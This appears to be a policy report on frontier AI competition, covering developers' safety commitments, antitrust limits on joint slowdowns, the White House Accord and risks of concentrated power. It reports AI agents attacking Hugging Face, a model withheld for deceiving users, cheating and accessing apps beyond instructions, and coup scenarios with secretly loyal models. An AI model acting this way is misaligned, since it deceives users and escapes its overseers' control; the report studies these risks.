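Outsiders could also estimate how many incidents a developer misses. Suppose a company finds 80 incidents in its transcripts, and an independent team searching the same transcripts finds 50, including 40 that the company had already found. The company's search seems to catch about 80% of incidents, which implies a total of roughly 100, including about 10 that neither search found. The true total would be higher if both searches tend to miss the same well-hidden cases.

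It would also help to know why OpenAI let the test continue on June 27 and resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices behind its response, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover them. If stopping would have put the company behind its rivals, competition was part of the cause, and a common rule on pace might have prevented the attack. If staff didn't understand what they were seeing, a developer with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

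## What developers did with their safety commitments

Frontier developers have put in writing how they would respond if a rival got ahead or took fewer precautions. They date and revise these documents, so outsiders can compare versions to see whether promises weakened as competition grew. One problem with this evidence is that each company writes both the promise and the official reason for changing it.

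### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the development of AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

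This was a plan to end the race by joining forces with the leader. It would be hard to apply now, because OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help, and the clause covers only a project that is ahead. When three companies are within a few months of each other, it isn't clear which should step aside. The 2018 Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because the company thought policy and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough.

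OpenAI seems to have stopped repeating the promise without formally withdrawing it. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, but Euronews (2026) pointed out that the statement of principles it published that April doesn't mention stepping aside. Euronews also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He now proposes sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring, whereas the Charter's answer to a dangerous race was to have fewer competitors.

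OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The timing suggests that investors influenced the change at least as much as rival developers did.

### If a rival is careless

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

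OpenAI set four conditions for such an adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards block only 50%. OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 90% would do little harm, since attackers would use the rival's model anyway. This argument is reasonable for misuse but fails for loss of control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents any less likely to break out of a test. Yet OpenAI didn't limit the clause to misuse, and the framework also covers AI self-improvement.

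The clause also means that one careless company could lead to weaker safeguards at other companies. Having few developers makes this less likely only if those developers are careful. OpenAI's condition refers to any "frontier AI developer", including those in China.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that Anthropic would need before building or releasing more capable models. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. The commitment applied whether or not other developers took similar precautions, though Anthropic said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly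 that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic narrowed some of the requirements before it dropped the promise. In May 2025, the month it first put its third level of safeguards into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. It based the change on its assessment of the risk rather than on competition from rivals. The biological weapons risk, it said, came mainly from many people getting around a model's safeguards, so a few employees capable of stealing the model didn't add much.

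The larger change came on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

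Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, but they now depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Yes, until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it matches their precautions |
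| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| A close competitor has weak precautions | No |

The last row is an inference, because the policy doesn't address that case. People who worry about a race have that case in mind, and it is probably the closest to the present situation. The first row supports the idea that a leading position protects safety, since Anthropic promises more caution when it has time to spare. But the protection lasts only as long as the lead, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has one.

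Competition was only part of the explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- It was harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.
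- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had acted slowly.
- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It gave up the promise because it expected a race in which careless developers would pull ahead while a careful one paused, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

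Anthropic replaced the promise with more disclosure. It now publishes safety goals, grades itself on them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Readers can see more of what the company is doing but have fewer commitments to hold it to. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

Anthropic built safeguards to comply with earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it withdrew its promise to pause before facing a case where pausing would be expensive, which is when the promise mattered most. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. That goes too far, given the safeguards Anthropic built.

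### When OpenAI held back

Six months later, the companies seemed to have swapped roles. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI, which was also dealing with the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face, determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that same month that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

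Stricter standards slowed OpenAI's research but delayed its product only briefly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone takes additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and needed stronger safeguards, and the company launched the model that month.

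Then, on September 28, OpenAI canceled the October release of an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was also too deceptive for the company's standards and went beyond what people had asked for without checking with them.

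OpenAI had finished a model and set a release date, but gave up the release after its own tests found safety problems. This is the best recent evidence that a developer will give up a release for safety reasons while rivals are close. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

Still, OpenAI probably gave up less by canceling this release than it would have at another time. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers therefore already had a strong new model, and a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held this one back for commercial reasons alone. A model that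 customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people would be a harder test of the company's safety commitments.

### The race to the top

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that competition can also make developers more careful. In his "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, then uses market pressure to get others to adopt it. He stresses that the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

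Amodei describes recruitment in more detail than the other mechanisms. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice there. When these candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

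Some of the history fits the claim that developers copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own, and OpenAI's does date from 2023. Several companies also built filters like Anthropic's to block questions about biological weapons. But most frameworks came after governments asked for them at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and some laws now require them. Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own recollection, and nobody has published counts of candidates or of the practices that spread this way.

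Recruits can reward companies only for safety practices they can see, and rivals will copy cheap practices more readily than expensive ones. Anthropic says it could implement its third level of safeguards at reasonable cost. Pausing a major training run would cost far more, and by 2026 Anthropic no longer promised to pause alone. Its retreat also gave other companies an example to follow, and Mowshowitz asks why any of them should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

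Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence on the others, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, though it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can check some of these sacrifices, such as the decision in April 2026 not to sell Mythos Preview, the company's best model, to the public. But they can't observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, so they can't tell whether its example has outweighed the acceleration.

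A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety on November 18, 2026, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral pause commitments. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Such a mixed group can't all want the same alternative, and the number of signatures is evidence of distrust, not of how safe Anthropic is compared with its rivals. The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss because Amodei concedes part of it.

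The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had gone further in October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged safety-minded employees to quit. This would remove the people Amodei's mechanism depends on, since recruits can't reward the more careful developer if they refuse to work for any of them. But the threat of leaving may also influence companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused in August. By then its head of safety systems, among others, had already left. Whether departures make a company safer depends on whether it changes to keep its remaining staff or carries on with people who are less worried about safety.

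### Do the leading developers score better?

If a strong market position gave companies room to be careful, the leading developers should have better safety policies than the rest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* allows a rough comparison of twelve companies' policies. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine define capability thresholds, the capability levels at which a company must add protections.

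The leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have all three elements. So do Magic, a small startup, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the world, isn't on the list of companies with capability thresholds, although it mainly sells chips. Size is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy with all three elements.

A checklist can't show how demanding those parts are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, rates twelve frameworks in more depth. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, which cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The ratings measure what companies commit to, which is the right thing to measure for a regulator that relies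 on the frameworks, but a company can score well and still miss warnings. OpenAI had a detailed framework in force when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Ratings also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues published theirs in December 2025, and Anthropic replaced its policy two months later. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its own policy, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Even if an up-to-date ranking put the leading companies on top, it wouldn't show that their lead made them careful, because they also have more money for safety staff, more capable models to worry about and more attention from governments.

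### What else changed at the same time

Rivalry grew between 2018 and 2026, but so did other things that might affect a safety policy. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a company worth more than $500 billion. An eventual stock market listing would add to the pressure to make money for shareholders, according to The Fletcher School. By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list. Investors would push for faster releases even if a company had no close competitor, so a weaker safety commitment might reflect their influence rather than rivalry.

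Government policy pushed developers toward both weaker and stronger commitments. Anthropic cited the lack of federal action as a reason to promise less, but OpenAI published a governance framework to show how its practices met Californian and European rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the government also had OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages. OpenAI announced that it was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due at the White House, but an outsider can't tell from the timing whether politics influenced the decision.

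The models also became more dangerous. OpenAI's August pause followed a serious accident and a test result that its existing framework treated as critical. Competition hadn't eased, so the danger probably explains the change better than rivalry does. Leadership matters too, because OpenAI's executives can approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations. Another chief executive with the same rivals and test results might have released the model.

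The companies' stated reasons don't separate these influences either, since a company can blame competitors when it wants to drop a burdensome promise, or call an ordinary product delay a safety decision to look responsible. The order of events doesn't show a simple effect of being ahead. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview while it seemed to lead in hacking ability, which fits its promise to use a lead for safety. But OpenAI paused in August without a clear lead, while Anthropic saw no need to pause.

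OpenAI's clause on careless rivals could eventually provide a clearer case. If OpenAI relaxed a requirement under that clause, it would have to say so and confirm that another developer's release had changed the risks. Researchers could then examine a specific release and OpenAI's response to it, provided OpenAI keeps the clause when it rewrites the framework.

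## Attempts to coordinate, and what antitrust law allows

A developer that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic gave this concern as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. The concern would matter much less if the main developers slowed down together, and in the fall of 2026 several of their leaders said they favored doing so. But competitors that agree to slow development or delay releases may be breaking American antitrust law, even if their only aim is safety.

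### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei proposed three steps for pacing the frontier:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledges that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
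3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks time is short because AI is doing more of the work of building its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.

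Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably, according to Karpf. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and says all three agreed within hours. Trent suspects that slowing frontier development would mainly protect the companies already at the frontier.

Companies and governments have done much less than they have endorsed. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, when Amodei published a second essay. On the second step, developers have agreed to meet regularly about standards but not to limit their speed. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small part of the third step.

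The November essay relies more on legislation and outlines a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, have the models tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep AI systems from building their own successors without people (full recursive self-improvement). The fifth element is pacing frontier development. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

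### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering the justification. If three car makers agreed to build fewer cars, they couldn't defend themselves by showing that the agreement would reduce road deaths.

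The section applies only to agreements. A company that decides for itself to slow down, even under public pressure, runs little legal risk, but slowing down alone achieves less than slowing down together with other developers.

Safety may not be a good defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would worsen engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

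Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought or sold anything in the market. Still, a company's lawyers have to plan for years of litigation and for triple damages. Federal officials can't remove that risk by promising not to prosecute, because customers and state attorneys general can sue too.

### Four agreements, from easy to hard

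Sharing information about threats is the easiest kind of coordination to defend. Suppose OpenAI notices thousands of accounts that seem to be distilling its models and gives Anthropic the accounts' network addresses. Neither company produces less or charges more as a result. Federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that they didn't see antitrust law as an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity threats, and Congress passed an exemption for it the next year.

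Developers are cautious anyway. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Meserole said they had been careful even when discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Much of the evidence for this fear comes from companies that would benefit from looser rules, and the article concedes that rivalry also discourages cooperation. But countering distillation would protect these companies' own models from copying, so they seem to have little reason to invent a legal fear that stops them from discussing it.

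Shared safety tests are also likely to be lawful, at least while they remain research. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only of models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm. The legal risk grows if a test becomes a condition for selling a model. For example, if the leading companies designed a test that cost $50 million to run, they could shut out startups without improving safety.

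An agreement to delay releases is much harder to defend. The US government's voluntary review lasts up to 30 days. Several companies might give reviewers 90 days, but only if their rivals did the same. Just Security warns that antitrust fears would probably stop them from arranging this, even if the extra time would be useful. Agreeing to keep products off the market looks like restricting output, which the joint research law doesn't cover.

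The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how it is arranged. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small. The risk is higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, because one company's failed test still stops another company's product. A formal agreement among the developers is riskiest, since a court could treat it as illegal per se.

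A joint limit on capability growth would probably be the hardest to defend. It would restrict research as well as sales, and it would apply even when no particular model had failed a test. Developers would have to define the limit, monitor each other and punish cheating for it to work. Felstead points out that these steps also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. A vague understanding would be harder to challenge in court, but developers could break it more easily.

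European law raises similar problems. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. It makes an exception for agreements that promote technical progress, if consumers share the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. The EU regards joint research as most likely to bring progress when the partners "contribute complementary skills, assets or activities" (quoted in Felstead). Joint testing fits that description better than a joint slowdown does. Most developers also sell their models in Europe, where an American exemption wouldn't protect them.

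### The exemption bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would remove much of the legal risk. They presented it mainly as a defense against China, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) emphasizes espionage and distillation. But the text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), also covers help with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these.

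The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance to deal with a covered risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce such a risk. This wording is broad enough to cover all four agreements, including a joint limit on capability growth. Before starting a delay or limit, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, but they wouldn't have to wait for its approval.

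If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, which under the bill means that any other purposes played no more than an insubstantial part. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement would probably increase the covered risks overall.

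Companies that exchanged the addresses of suspicious accounts could prove an exclusive purpose fairly easily. Companies that slowed down together would find it harder, because they would also save billions of dollars on computing and could profit from their current models for longer. A plaintiff could argue that these financial benefits were part of the purpose. The bill might therefore give the least reassurance to companies considering a joint slowdown, which need it most.

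The bill also has gaps in its safeguards against anticompetitive conduct. It sets no limit on the length of a delay, and it keeps the companies' notices out of public records, so customers and smaller rivals might not know about an agreement. Its explicit warning against price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to the part on sharing information. Companies that used a joint delay to raise prices would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but somebody would first have to find out and sue.

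Google supports the bill alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a six-month pause, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Members of the House introduced a matching bill the same day. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* lists the Senate bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as its latest step. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill.

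### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

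- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The companies should also make sure their models don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this.

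These measures are sensible, and some address failures that had already happened. OpenAI's staff saw warnings for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a second team assigned to follow up such warnings might have helped. But an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than evaluators with the daily access Amodei proposed.

The Accord has no legal penalties or new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord also sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model of the race, audits without such a limit reduce the risk but don't slow anyone down.

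The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The president's approval doesn't change the Sherman Act, so if those meetings led to an agreement on release dates, a customer or a state attorney general could still sue. The Accord states that Congress or regulators may eventually make its measures binding.

### Who should set the pace?

Critics of these plans mostly accept that AI is dangerous. Karpf, who objects to letting the industry police itself, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing.

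Karpf thinks the embedded evaluators show the problem. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks let supervisors in because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid that much by Anthropic investors wouldn't be independent, and evaluators paid a fifth of it would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

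This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluation, but a weaker one to Amodei's whole proposal, since he also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer. A law could set the evaluators' pay, prevent a company from dismissing them and bar them from joining it for some years, rather than leaving those details to Anthropic.

Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they propose a structure for developers to talk about safety until Washington provides "real leadership". Their suspicion is more justified for the broad power to delay products in the Schiff–Banks bill than for the sharing of warnings about hackers, which gives companies little chance to exploit their customers.

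Antitrust experts also seem skeptical of an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a symposium published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most contributors opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety under current law. A third doubted that developers had the right incentives and wanted the government to regulate them directly. Only one of the seven responses it quotes was open to an exemption, and that contributor would also have accepted guidance.

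Guidance would be faster than legislation, and agencies could easily change it as the technology changed. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for public comments on replacing them. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, though a Just Security article says this often takes months. The article argues that guidance isn't enough because it can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. It isn't neutral, since it comes from people who developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, but it is right about the limits of guidance.

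The best solution probably depends on the type of agreement. Guidance could settle most doubts about sharing warnings and running common tests. Joint delays and limits on capability growth need a law, and one that requires them may be better than one that only permits them. Felstead notes that a company isn't conspiring with its competitors when it obeys a law that requires it to stop, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Such a law would also bind domestic developers that refused to join, and elected officials would set the pace, which answers Karpf's question better than an exemption does. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. He would also accept a narrower change that let companies restrict output in response to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review.

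### Anthropic's leaked bill

Direct regulation can still favor the industry if the industry writes it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On October 16, Politico published a different, confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

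Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

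Requiring a court's approval has some merit. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, it didn't publish its evidence, but a judge could at least have examined that evidence. However, proof of imminent catastrophe is a very high standard for a technology whose dangers often become clear only after an accident. Even OpenAI's staff let their test continue after a security alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator with the same information would have struggled to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

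The leak partly supports Karpf's suspicion. Anthropic publicly asked for strong rules while privately promoting a bill that safety advocates considered too weak. It may have thought a modest bill was more likely to pass, which is a common reason to compromise. However, lawmakers can judge that compromise properly only if they also hear from people who don't work for the companies.

### Do few participants make agreement easier?

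A small group can meet more easily. Six companies form 15 pairs, while thirty would form 435. The six companies in the Accord signed it less than three weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. By contrast, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused, as Felstead recalls.

But the Accord asked for much less than the letter did. Companies that sign it can keep their plans, release dates and computing budgets, apart from the cost of the controls. Having few participants made it easier to get signatures on a modest agreement, but the same group has not yet accepted a limit that would make one of them give up its lead. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but no one has yet tested that offer.

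Concentration can make an agreement harder to defend in court. An agreement to release models later is more useful for safety when it covers more of the market, but broad coverage also makes it look more like a cartel because customers have fewer alternatives. They would have few if the three leading developers agreed to delay, but plenty if only two small startups out of fifty did.

Developers outside the agreement limit what it can achieve. Suppose followers abroad are five months behind, roughly as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind Claude Mythos 5 in hacking. If the leaders halved their pace and the followers kept theirs, the followers would catch up after ten months. The leaders would have made only five months' progress by then, so the agreement would have delayed the frontier by five months. Stopping completely would also delay it by five months. As long as the followers keep their pace,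 the leaders can't delay the frontier by more than their lead, and Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because followers depend partly on the leaders. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that American models once led by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. If the leaders released stronger models less often, followers would have less to copy. Cooperation against distillation could therefore make a later slowdown more effective, and it is among the easiest agreements to defend legally. Export controls on chips could also help, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking an agreement with China.

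Cooperation against distillation has a similar problem with outsiders. If several American companies have comparable models, a follower needs access to only one of them. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The Accord includes SpaceXAI but leaves out every Chinese developer and Amazon, which makes the leading American open-weight model. Congress could bring Amazon in by law, but it would need China's cooperation to bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

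## Harms that concentration itself can cause

An agreement to slow down would leave the most capable models with the same few companies, and perhaps with the officials who supervise them. The companies or officials might use the models to seize power, or use their influence to get favorable rules. Even if they behave well, a fault in one of the models could affect everyone who depends on it.

### Seizing power without many helpers

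Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and most other people to keep working. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

The paper analyzes scenarios, so it describes how such a coup could happen but doesn't estimate how likely one is. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, a level far beyond the systems of April 2025. Some of its scenarios assume that governments and armies have already handed important work over to AI.

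A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander in chief even when an order might be illegal, which would remove the check that human soldiers sometimes provide by refusing. A company executive could have models built with a secret loyalty. Those models would help train the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until an army bought a system that had it. A few people could also keep the best AI hacking and planning abilities to themselves and use them against everyone else.

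Forethought combines these dangers in a hypothetical example. The head of a single US government project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to make every later system secretly loyal to him. The military buys drones and tanks with this hidden loyalty, and he uses them to surround the White House. A plotter might not need most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

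Having several developers doesn't remove this danger, because power can also become concentrated inside each company. Hundreds of employees may know what a new model can do today, but if AI takes over their research, perhaps only a few executives will. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher with a single project but still serious with several.

Some steps in these scenarios are doubtful. In 2025, giving a prominent model a secret loyalty would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Detection methods will also improve, and armies have good reason to test what they buy. A plotter would also need AI that reliably obeys, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But misaligned AI might still help a plotter take over and then seize power for itself.

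A government that replaced civil servants with loyal AI could expand surveillance and censorship, or target its opponents, without any military robots. That seems a more likely early danger than a coup using robots.

### One project or several?

Merging developers would remove some of the people best able to expose abuse. Rival companies have the expertise to spot a competitor's wrongdoing and a reason to report it. They also sell their new models quickly to keep up with each other, while a single project could keep its best models to itself. Forethought adds that a single project would probably become closely tied to the government, partly because a president has more time to deal with one project than with several.

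A government could build checks into the project, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or barring the project from lobbying, buying advertisements and investing in the media. But Forethought considers these checks less robust than competition, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than it can create a rival. A powerful enough project might also ignore them.

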